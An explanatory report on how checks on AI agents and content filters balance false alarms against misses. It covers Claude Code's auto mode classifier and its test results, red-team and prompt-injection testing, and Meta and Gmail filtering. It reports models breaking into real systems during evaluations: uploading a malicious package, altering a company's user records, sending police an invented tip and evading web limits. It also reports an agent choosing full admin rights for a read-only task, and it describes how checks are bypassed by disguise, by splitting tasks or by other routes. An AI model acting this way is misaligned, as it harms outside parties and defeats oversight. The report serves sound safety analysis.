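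The harness receives the exact command before the command runs. A permission rule can make the harness block every deletion on the server or ask the user first. Such rules are predictable, but they match the text of a command, not its effect. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule written for one form of a command doesn't cover the same command written another way. A simple rule also can't account for what the user asked for.

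A sandbox with no connection to the code server would stop the deletion however the agent worded the command. So would a narrow credential, such as an access key that can read from the server but can't delete anything. These controls work without anyone interpreting the request, so they also block deletions the user wants. Agents don't always choose the narrowest permissions. In another case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

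The code server is the last place where the deletion can be stopped. It can store facts about each branch, such as who last worked on it and whether someone has marked it as protected, and it can require a person to confirm a deletion. But it doesn't receive the conversation, and if the agent uses the engineer's own credentials, the request may not show that a program sent it. A rule on the server applies to everyone who connects, including agents whose makers installed no checks. The final checksum in Saltzer and colleagues' file transfer example similarly catches errors from every earlier step.

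### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one check in the harness, Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of Claude Code's requests for the user's approval with an automatic decision. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

Fixed rules handle the simplest tool calls. Tools that only read or search files can run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder can also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them later. Users can add rules that always allow, always block or always ask about particular commands, and the harness applies these rules before it runs a classifier.

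Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Many users had written rules like this to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one rule that let shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval.

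Most other actions go to the classifier, which is itself a Claude model working from written instructions. These actions include shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier works in two stages, which keeps costs down in the same way as Anthropic's newer classifiers for weapons requests:

- A quick filter gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
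- If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The default instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block. These include destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security, relying on untrusted code and skipping a review on shared systems. The ban on leaking data is currently absolute, and companies can add other absolute bans. Most of the remaining blocks do not apply if the user has directly and specifically described the action.

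By default, the classifier treats everything except the project folder and the repositories linked to it as external, so a company has to list any other servers it wants the classifier to trust.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasons

The harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's commentary and the tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from the classifier's input because an agent can produce a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user already approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept it. Tool results are also removed because attackers can hide prompt injections in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the agent's command, which would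 send passwords to an unfamiliar address, and the user's messages contain no such request.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

With the chosen design, the classifier can't verify what the agent has looked up. If an agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts that don't depend on the agent's account, such as whether a repository is public and whether the project contains unsaved changes that a command might discard.

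A separate probe scans each web page, file or other tool result for text that resembles a prompt injection before the agent reads it. If the probe finds any, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning telling the agent to be suspicious and return to the user's request. To succeed, an attacker has to evade the scan or overcome its warning, and then redirect the agent into proposing an action that looks safe to a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's text.

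When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent gets its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so everything in them can look authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when an agent hands over a task and again when the results come back. The classifier can block the handover, but it only adds a warning when the results come back.

### "Clean up old branches", step by step

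Listing the branches changes nothing, so the quick filter should let that command through. The deletion is a shell command that affects a shared server, so the classifier has to decide unless the user has written a rule that covers it.

The classifier receives the user's four-word request and the delete command but not the list of branches, so it can't tell whether the branches are old or who created them. It can still block the deletion, because the request was vague, the command is destructive and the user may only have meant local branches. Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

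The harness then sends the agent the reason for the block and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent might show the user a list of branches and ask which ones to delete. If the user replies, "Delete these three from the server", the user has specified the exact action, so the classifier can allow it.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops relying on the classifier and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run instead. A mistaken denial therefore usually leads to only one retry, but these limits also let an overeager agent make more than one attempt before a person finds out.

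### The March results

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False positive rate on real tool calls | Miss rate on real overeager actions | Miss rate on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

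If nearly all of the 10,000 tool calls were harmless, the quick filter would have stopped about 850 of them, and the second stage would then have released all but about 40 of those. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared record of earlier work, but the classifier sometimes treated this sort of request as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

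The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the quick filter, so the 6.6% may look better than it would on new cases.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully read every command.

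### How carefully people approve commands

Few users seem to be in that careful group. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. They may pay more attention to plans or find more to disagree with in them.

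Anthropic tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, then recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

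The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands.

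The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, although even the early figure is very low.

The study's strength is that people and software judged the same commands. Its main weakness is that the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer might check more carefully when a command could delete their employer's customer database. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while in real use, whether an action is overeager often depends on what the user meant, so the 89% may not apply to those cases.

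### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that let the company use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

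These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Users also choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three corporate customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if those users are careful.

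Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more adversarial test. Over two weeks, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

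The withheld attacks show that Anthropic fixed more than the examples Apollo had given it. But all the attacks came from one team and were deliberately malicious, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode misses an honest mistake.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves, and auto mode had very little room to improve on it.

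Anthropic published all of these results about its own product, the latest in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Independent research on similar checks is less encouraging. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best guard classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but it prevented only a few harmful outcomes. On 45 ordinary tasks that an agent could complete either safely or in a way that caused damage, the guard reduced harmful completions from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%).

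Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardian Agent Bench* that simple checks on tool calls recovered 19.9% of agents' failures. The checks mainly addressed errors such as missing information or skipped steps. Most of the team works for Vectara, which makes one of the agent platforms tested.

The companies that Vorwerck describes combine auto mode with other controls that limit the damage a wrong decision by the classifier can do. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands. Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions and routes their requests to many outside tools through a supervised intermediary. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stops auto mode from approving emails and other messages to people.

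### When the network boundary is missing

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems during safety tests. OpenAI reported first, on 21 July, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the Anthropic models' test environment connected to the internet, so they didn't need to break out.

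The tests were exercises in which a model tries to retrieve a secret from a simulated computer system. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts around its released models. In September, Anthropic described four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
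- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It downloaded user records and changed some of them.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A fault in the harness prevented this, and the model went on to break into an outsider's machine.

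Because the network was open and the harness had no live check, only the models themselves or the outside systems' defences could stop an action. The research model eventually stopped itself, although re-runs of the session suggest that this was partly luck. The outside companies had no warning that a test might reach them.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that a simple notice on the target system can help. When researchers re-ran Opus 4.7 from points in the original session, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a real business made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised this and assumed it had permission. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. A more forceful message in the user's instructions reduced the rate to zero.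 Mythos 5 was harder to deter and stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now requires testers to confirm that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation. It also runs a classifier during its own tests that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. It advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds the second statement is false may start to doubt whether anything else it encounters is real.

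The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

The cases Anthropic reported in October were less severe, but some came from everyday use inside the company. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude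 workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent the police an invented tip in one test. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

A network rule that only lists permitted websites wouldn't have blocked the false tip if the police site was on the list, because it would allow both reading a page and submitting a form with invented details. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose a broader control and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites but rules out tests that need the live web.

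### Review after the event

A check before execution must be quick and may use only part of the session, whereas a later reviewer has the whole record and can search it again when a new kind of problem emerges.

Anthropic already used automated monitors to review the work of its internal coding agents. In its August account, it acknowledged that it had given too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it generally reviewed only a sample of records. It found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records after OpenAI's disclosure. That search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January but which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

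The search gave Anthropic a much better idea of how common such incidents were and allowed it to notify the affected organisations. But the search came about seven months after the earliest break-in, too late to stop anyone's data from being exposed.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents to see how its existing checks would have performed. The results differed sharply between models:

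| Incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | What the monitor for later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The later review did badly on Mythos 5 because the monitor read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly wrote that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. This supports auto mode's rule against reading an agent's explanations. People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but by September it thought it had read the evidence in a biased way and relied too heavily on what the models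 wrote.

The research model posed the opposite problem, because its written reasoning revealed the harm while its individual actions looked much like a normal security exercise. Auto mode ignores such reasoning, and Anthropic suspects that auto mode's instructions to allow legitimate security exercises also contributed to the low block rate. A company that runs both kinds of check can catch some incidents that either one alone would miss.

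The percentages in the table can't show exactly what would have happened, because an agent may change course after a block. In a limited number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once auto mode had blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would eventually have stopped Mythos 5, but didn't run enough tests to measure how often the model would have got past the blocks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

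## What false alarms cost at each stage

When Anthropic replayed its incidents, auto mode would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. A stricter classifier would have blocked more of them, but also more of the ordinary work people use Claude Code for. How strict a check should be depends on how much harm missed actions and false alarms each cause.

### When blocking is worth it

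Suppose a check estimates that an item has a probability q of being harmful. Blocking the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − q) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a wrong block. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is q × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when q × C_FN is greater than (1 − q) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

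q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If blocking something harmless is as bad as letting something harmful through, the check should block anything more likely to be harmful than not. Paul Graham's spam filter blocked an email only if its estimated probability of being spam was above 0.9, which implies that he considered losing a legitimate email nine times as bad as receiving a spam message.

The costs in this table are illustrative, and only the ratio within each row matters.

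| Decision | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a miss | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a message to the spam folder | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Delete an account suspected of sending spam | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Block one command by an agent, which can try another way | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| End the agent's whole session | 50 | 200 | 20% |

Deleting an account needs strong evidence because the owner may lose years of messages and contacts. Blocking an agent's command needs much less, because a wrong block usually leads to one retry, while a missed harmful command could destroy a database. If the harness ended the session after every block, the threshold for blocking the same command would be 40 times as high. Auto mode's quick filter can flag commands on even weaker evidence, since it only sends them for a closer look.

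The rule works only if the check's estimates are accurate. A classifier may assign near certainty to a wrong label, as one did in an experiment described below.

### How many blocks are correct

As the earlier phishing example showed, most of a check's blocks can be wrong even when its error rates are low. With a base rate p, a miss rate m and a false positive rate f, the check correctly blocks p(1 − m) of all items and wrongly blocks (1 − p)f of them. The share of blocks that are correct is therefore:

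p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 17% of its blocks would be correct.

The quick filter alone, with a miss rate of 6.6% and a false positive rate of 8.5%, would block 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones. About 1% of its blocks would be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed base rates.

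| Assumed base rate | Correct blocks, both stages | Correct blocks, quick filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 1% |
| 1% | 68% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 92% |

The last row is closer to email, where perhaps half of incoming messages are unwanted. A mail filter with the quick filter's error rates would be right 92% of the time it blocked a message, but it would still be a bad filter because users would lose one in twelve legitimate messages.

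Conversely, auto mode can be useful even if most of its blocks are wrong. By the first table's values, stopping 83 harmful actions far outweighs 400 unnecessary retries. The second stage spares about 8,100 harmless actions and lets through about ten more harmful ones, so it is also worthwhile unless a miss is worse than about 780 retries. The 780 figure is rough because both miss rates come from only 52 actions.

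The 0.4% is uncertain too. Anthropic measured it on its employees' everyday tool calls and doesn't describe checking each one for harm. If ten of the 10,000 calls were harmful, some of the roughly 40 blocks were correct.

Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long session. If false alarms occur independently, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one. At one company Vorwerck describes, auto mode denied at least one action in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from false alarms.

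False alarms do more harm when a person has to deal with them, because people start to ignore the check or turn it off. A check that interrupts too often can therefore catch less than a more lenient one. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's command-line users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

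### What guarded agents lost

An agent may find another way to finish a task after a guard blocks an action, so the false positive rate doesn't show how much work is lost. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the lost work directly. Its guard checks each tool call against formal rules, such as a requirement that a customer confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. Five small models each attempted 278 simulated customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

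Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. When the guard blocked calls without giving a reason, they completed 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. When it also told the agents which rule the call had broken and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which isn't clearly different from either of the other results.

Agents made fewer repeated attempts when the guard explained its denials. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Most of the other denied actions may have been ones that no agent should have taken, so a low recovery rate isn't necessarily a loss.

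The customer service test had no separate set of harmless calls. Instead, it measured the guard's drawbacks by counting the legitimate tasks that agents failed to complete. The closest figure to a false alarm count is the 164 calls that the guard stopped only because two of its rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy. The guard also had few forbidden calls to prevent, as the agents made at least 33 across 1,390 tasks without it.

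A second test used harmless tasks from a prompt injection benchmark, with a policy that let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate on these tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Agents did as well as before on the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes. On the other tasks, most of the drop occurred because the policy withheld permissions, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't have prevented it.

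*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tested a guard on 280 attacks and 50 harmless actions typical of software development, such as reading files, installing packages and sending email. The default settings blocked 277 attacks and none of the harmless actions. The maximum-security settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 (36%) of the harmless actions. Fourteen of those false alarms came from a classifier trained to spot prompt injections in text. It labelled ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as attacks, with a confidence of 1.00.

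Fifty actions are too few to show that the default settings rarely cause false alarms. A guard that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions would have about an 8% chance of allowing all 50. Fokou also improved the rules after test runs revealed gaps, so the rules may perform worse on new cases.

The test contained far more attacks than harmless actions, which makes the maximum-security settings look better than they would in ordinary use. If one action in 1,000 were an attack, then for every 100,000 actions, those settings would stop about one more attack and block about 36,000 more harmless actions.

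Robots controlled by language models face the same trade-off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, ran 300 household tasks that their benchmark labels safe in a simulated home, and tested the same guards against jailbreaks. Some guards read the instruction before the robot plans anything, some read the finished plan, and others check each action just before the robot performs it. These are the results with GPT-4o as the planner:

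| Guard | What it checks | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Attacks it failed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, text only | Instruction | 2.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | Instruction | 1.7% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard, text only | Plan | 21.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | Plan | 11.7% | 66.1% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.4% | 80.5% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 91.0% | 7.2% |

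Moving the text-only Llama Guard from the instruction to the plan produced eight times as many false alarms and didn't catch more attacks. But results also depend on the guard. AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check individual actions, yet AgentSpec missed about 80% of attacks and RoboSafe only 7%. RoboSafe did this by stopping almost everything, which cut the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 64.8% without a guard to 11.3%.

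A guard can avoid many false alarms if it has access to the fact that makes an action unsafe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that read a database record, plan a change and find that something else has changed in the meantime. Suppose an agent is about to publish a dataset that has passed its quality check. The agent can safely continue if someone adds an audit note, but not if the data fails a new quality check.

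The test counted a change as harmless if the agent's action still met all its safety conditions. In 1,600 such cases, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked every action, and one that reacted only to changes in the same record blocked 80%. A third guard checked the safety conditions directly and blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write that the conditions covered, but the third missed all five hazards that the conditions didn't cover. Checking precise conditions can therefore reduce false alarms, but it catches only the hazards that someone anticipated when writing the conditions.

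Training can help where nobody can write down the conditions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose training focused more on whichever group it was judging less accurately, safe actions or unsafe ones. On benchmarks of ordinary user tasks, agents completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of their work with this guard than with one trained by the standard method, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points.

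### Mistaken removals on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided in January 2025 that its checks were too strict. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Meta had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In the formula above, that would make 80–90% of its blocks correct.

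Meta kept its automatic searches for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user's report, and it would raise the confidence threshold its systems use for removing posts.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

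A platform can halve its mistakes just by removing fewer posts, so the share of removals that are correct is a better test of accuracy. For the third quarter, Meta put that share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The Instagram figure is still within the range Meta started from. Meta measures these shares itself, and changes in what people post can affect them.

### Political mail in Gmail

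A long dispute over fundraising emails shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a false alarm. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) used more than a hundred Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts to sign up for messages from candidates in the 2020 US elections. They found that the filters had political biases, which differed between services. Gmail flagged about 68% of Republican campaign emails and 8% of Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*.

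The 68% figure doesn't mean that Google targeted Republicans. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson's Ridiculous Crusade*, an opinion piece, points out that other providers caught more Democratic mail, and that Gmail's gap disappeared once users marked messages themselves. The two parties' campaigns may also send mail differently. Eric Wilson, who runs a Republican-aligned campaign technology group, has said that Democrats' email infrastructure gave them an advantage unrelated to their message.

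Republicans complained to the Federal Election Commission that Google was in effect making an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, accepting that the filter served commercial purposes, according to Election Law Blog.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) had also sued Google in October 2022. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) describes the RNC's allegations that the filtering stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail, and that its spam rate was within Google's suggested limits. A low complaint rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are unlikely to report a message that is already in their spam folder. An appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in January 2026. The court did not consider Google a "common carrier" under California law, like an airline or taxi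 service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026).

By then, another dispute had begun over links to WinRed, a Republican donation site. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, warned Google's parent company that filtering Republican messages while delivering similar Democratic ones might be an unfair or deceptive practice. His letter relied on recent news reports and didn't announce an investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Google said an outside company had put WinRed on a blocklist after campaigns sent links to people who hadn't signed up for their emails, Reason (2025) reported. A campaign with a carefully built mailing list could therefore be penalised for what other campaigns had done.

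Google stopped using the blocklist on 15 September 2025, according to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). The article describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that spam filtering during two periods of 2025 cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, so the total depends heavily on how much the researchers expected each missing donor to give. The estimate measures the loss to campaigns and doesn't show how many recipients wanted the emails.

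Google has since changed its approach to political senders. From 8 September 2026, campaigns, parties and other political committees can apply to become "verified senders", whose mail can bypass Gmail's spam filters (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). They must register with an election authority and pass identity and background checks. A sender breaks the programme's rules if users mark more than 0.3% of its emails as spam over 14 days, so a campaign that sends 100,000 emails in that time could receive up to 300 complaints and stay within the limit. The programme should reduce false alarms, but recipients will have to deal with more unwanted mail themselves.

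### Who pays for a mistake

When a filter wrongly moves a message to the spam folder, it harms both the sender and the recipient, and they may not find out. The recipient can find the message by checking the folder. The sender may have to infer the problem from a drop in replies or donations, and the appeals court's ruling suggests that a lawsuit is unlikely to help. If the filter misses a scam, the recipient usually bears the loss.

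When a social network removes a post by mistake, the user usually gets a notice and can appeal, but the post may have lost its audience by the time an appeal succeeds. A missed fake image harms the person pictured, who may not use the platform. Since neither mistake harms the platform much directly, the law can strongly influence its threshold for removal. The Take It Down Act penalises missed removals but not mistaken ones, which encourages platforms to remove doubtful images.

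A chatbot user learns of a refusal immediately and can reword the request or try another service, so most wrong refusals do little harm. But a chemist who keeps getting them may have no practical way to appeal. When a check misses something harmful, the person hurt is often a stranger to both the user and the provider.

An agent may recover from a wrong block before its user notices. The company using the agent bears the delay and often any damage from harmful actions the checks miss, so it has good reason to weigh the two fairly. It has less reason to do so when the agent can damage someone else's systems. In the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, the harm fell on companies that had no say in how strict the checks were.

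## How checks are bypassed and what layers add

A check's error rates apply only to the items that reach it. A mail filter that misses 3% of phishing emails can't stop a scam sent by text message, and a classifier that reviews an agent's commands can't block a change the agent makes some other way. Attackers look for such gaps, but an agent can also take an unchecked route when it is only trying to finish its task.

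### Four kinds of bypass

Sometimes a harmful item takes a path the check doesn't cover. A platform's scanner can't check a fake image that circulates in a private chat on another app. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode also covered that path and blocked the attempt, but a rule that protected only the drive would not have. Checks in the harness and at distribution are the most exposed to this kind of bypass, because both have many parallel routes. A check on the target system is less exposed, since every route to that system ends there.

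Other items reach the check but are disguised to get past it. Rewording a request or altering a picture can be enough. Disguise can defeat any check that interprets content, including most classifiers at generation and on platforms, but not a sandbox or a read-only access key. Anthropic tries to limit disguise in auto mode by instructing the classifier to judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to assess the script's contents.

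A harmful task can also be split into parts that each look harmless, which defeats checks that judge one item at a time. Generation is the most exposed stage because a user can spread the parts over several conversations, accounts or providers. Anthropic's newer weapons classifier assesses an answer together with its request, which helps within a single exchange. Auto mode similarly treats a chain of joined commands as one action. A social network is better placed to catch propaganda because the posts have to appear there to reach anyone, but someone who collects partial answers about a weapon never has to combine them in public.

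Finally, the user can move to a provider that doesn't have the check. This mainly weakens checks on generation. It weakens checks on platforms less, though the growth of other deepfake forums around the time MrDeepfakes closed suggests that users switch there too. It hardly affects checks on a company's own mail server or file store, because an attacker who wants that company's data can't get it from a different company.

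A more accurate classifier helps against disguise and, if it can examine enough of the history, against splitting. Greater accuracy does not help with items that bypass it or users who have left.

### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security. One of them, complete mediation, addresses paths that checks don't cover. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on the paper, states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

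The rule also affects where a check should go. Suppose an online shop checks the price of an order only in the customer's browser. The customer can alter the browser, so the shop has to check the price again on its own server, which every order must pass through. For an agent, the equivalent place is often the file store or database, which can reject a change no matter which tool the agent used.

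Nobody can apply complete mediation to harmful content as a whole. The provider of a hosted model can check every request to that model, but no company handles the requests to all models. A mail provider can check every message it delivers to its users, but not those they get through other apps. So complete mediation works best when someone is protecting a particular thing, such as a mailbox or database, and controls every way into it.

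Another of the eight principles is to permit only what a rule allows. A list of permitted actions blocks harmful actions its author didn't think of, which a list of forbidden actions would let through. But a list of permitted actions also blocks harmless actions the author forgot to include. These false alarms can be a serious drawback, as Sankar and colleagues' test of a read-only policy showed.

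Checking everything also takes time. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project folder without calling the classifier, partly because a call for every edit would slow down routine programming.

### An outside test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong with that exemption. The study gave Claude Code 128 requests covering four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. There was no attacker, and the user always wanted something legitimate. The requests differed in how directly they stated the action, how many items they could match and whether live systems could be affected. One of the vaguer requests included the phrase "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

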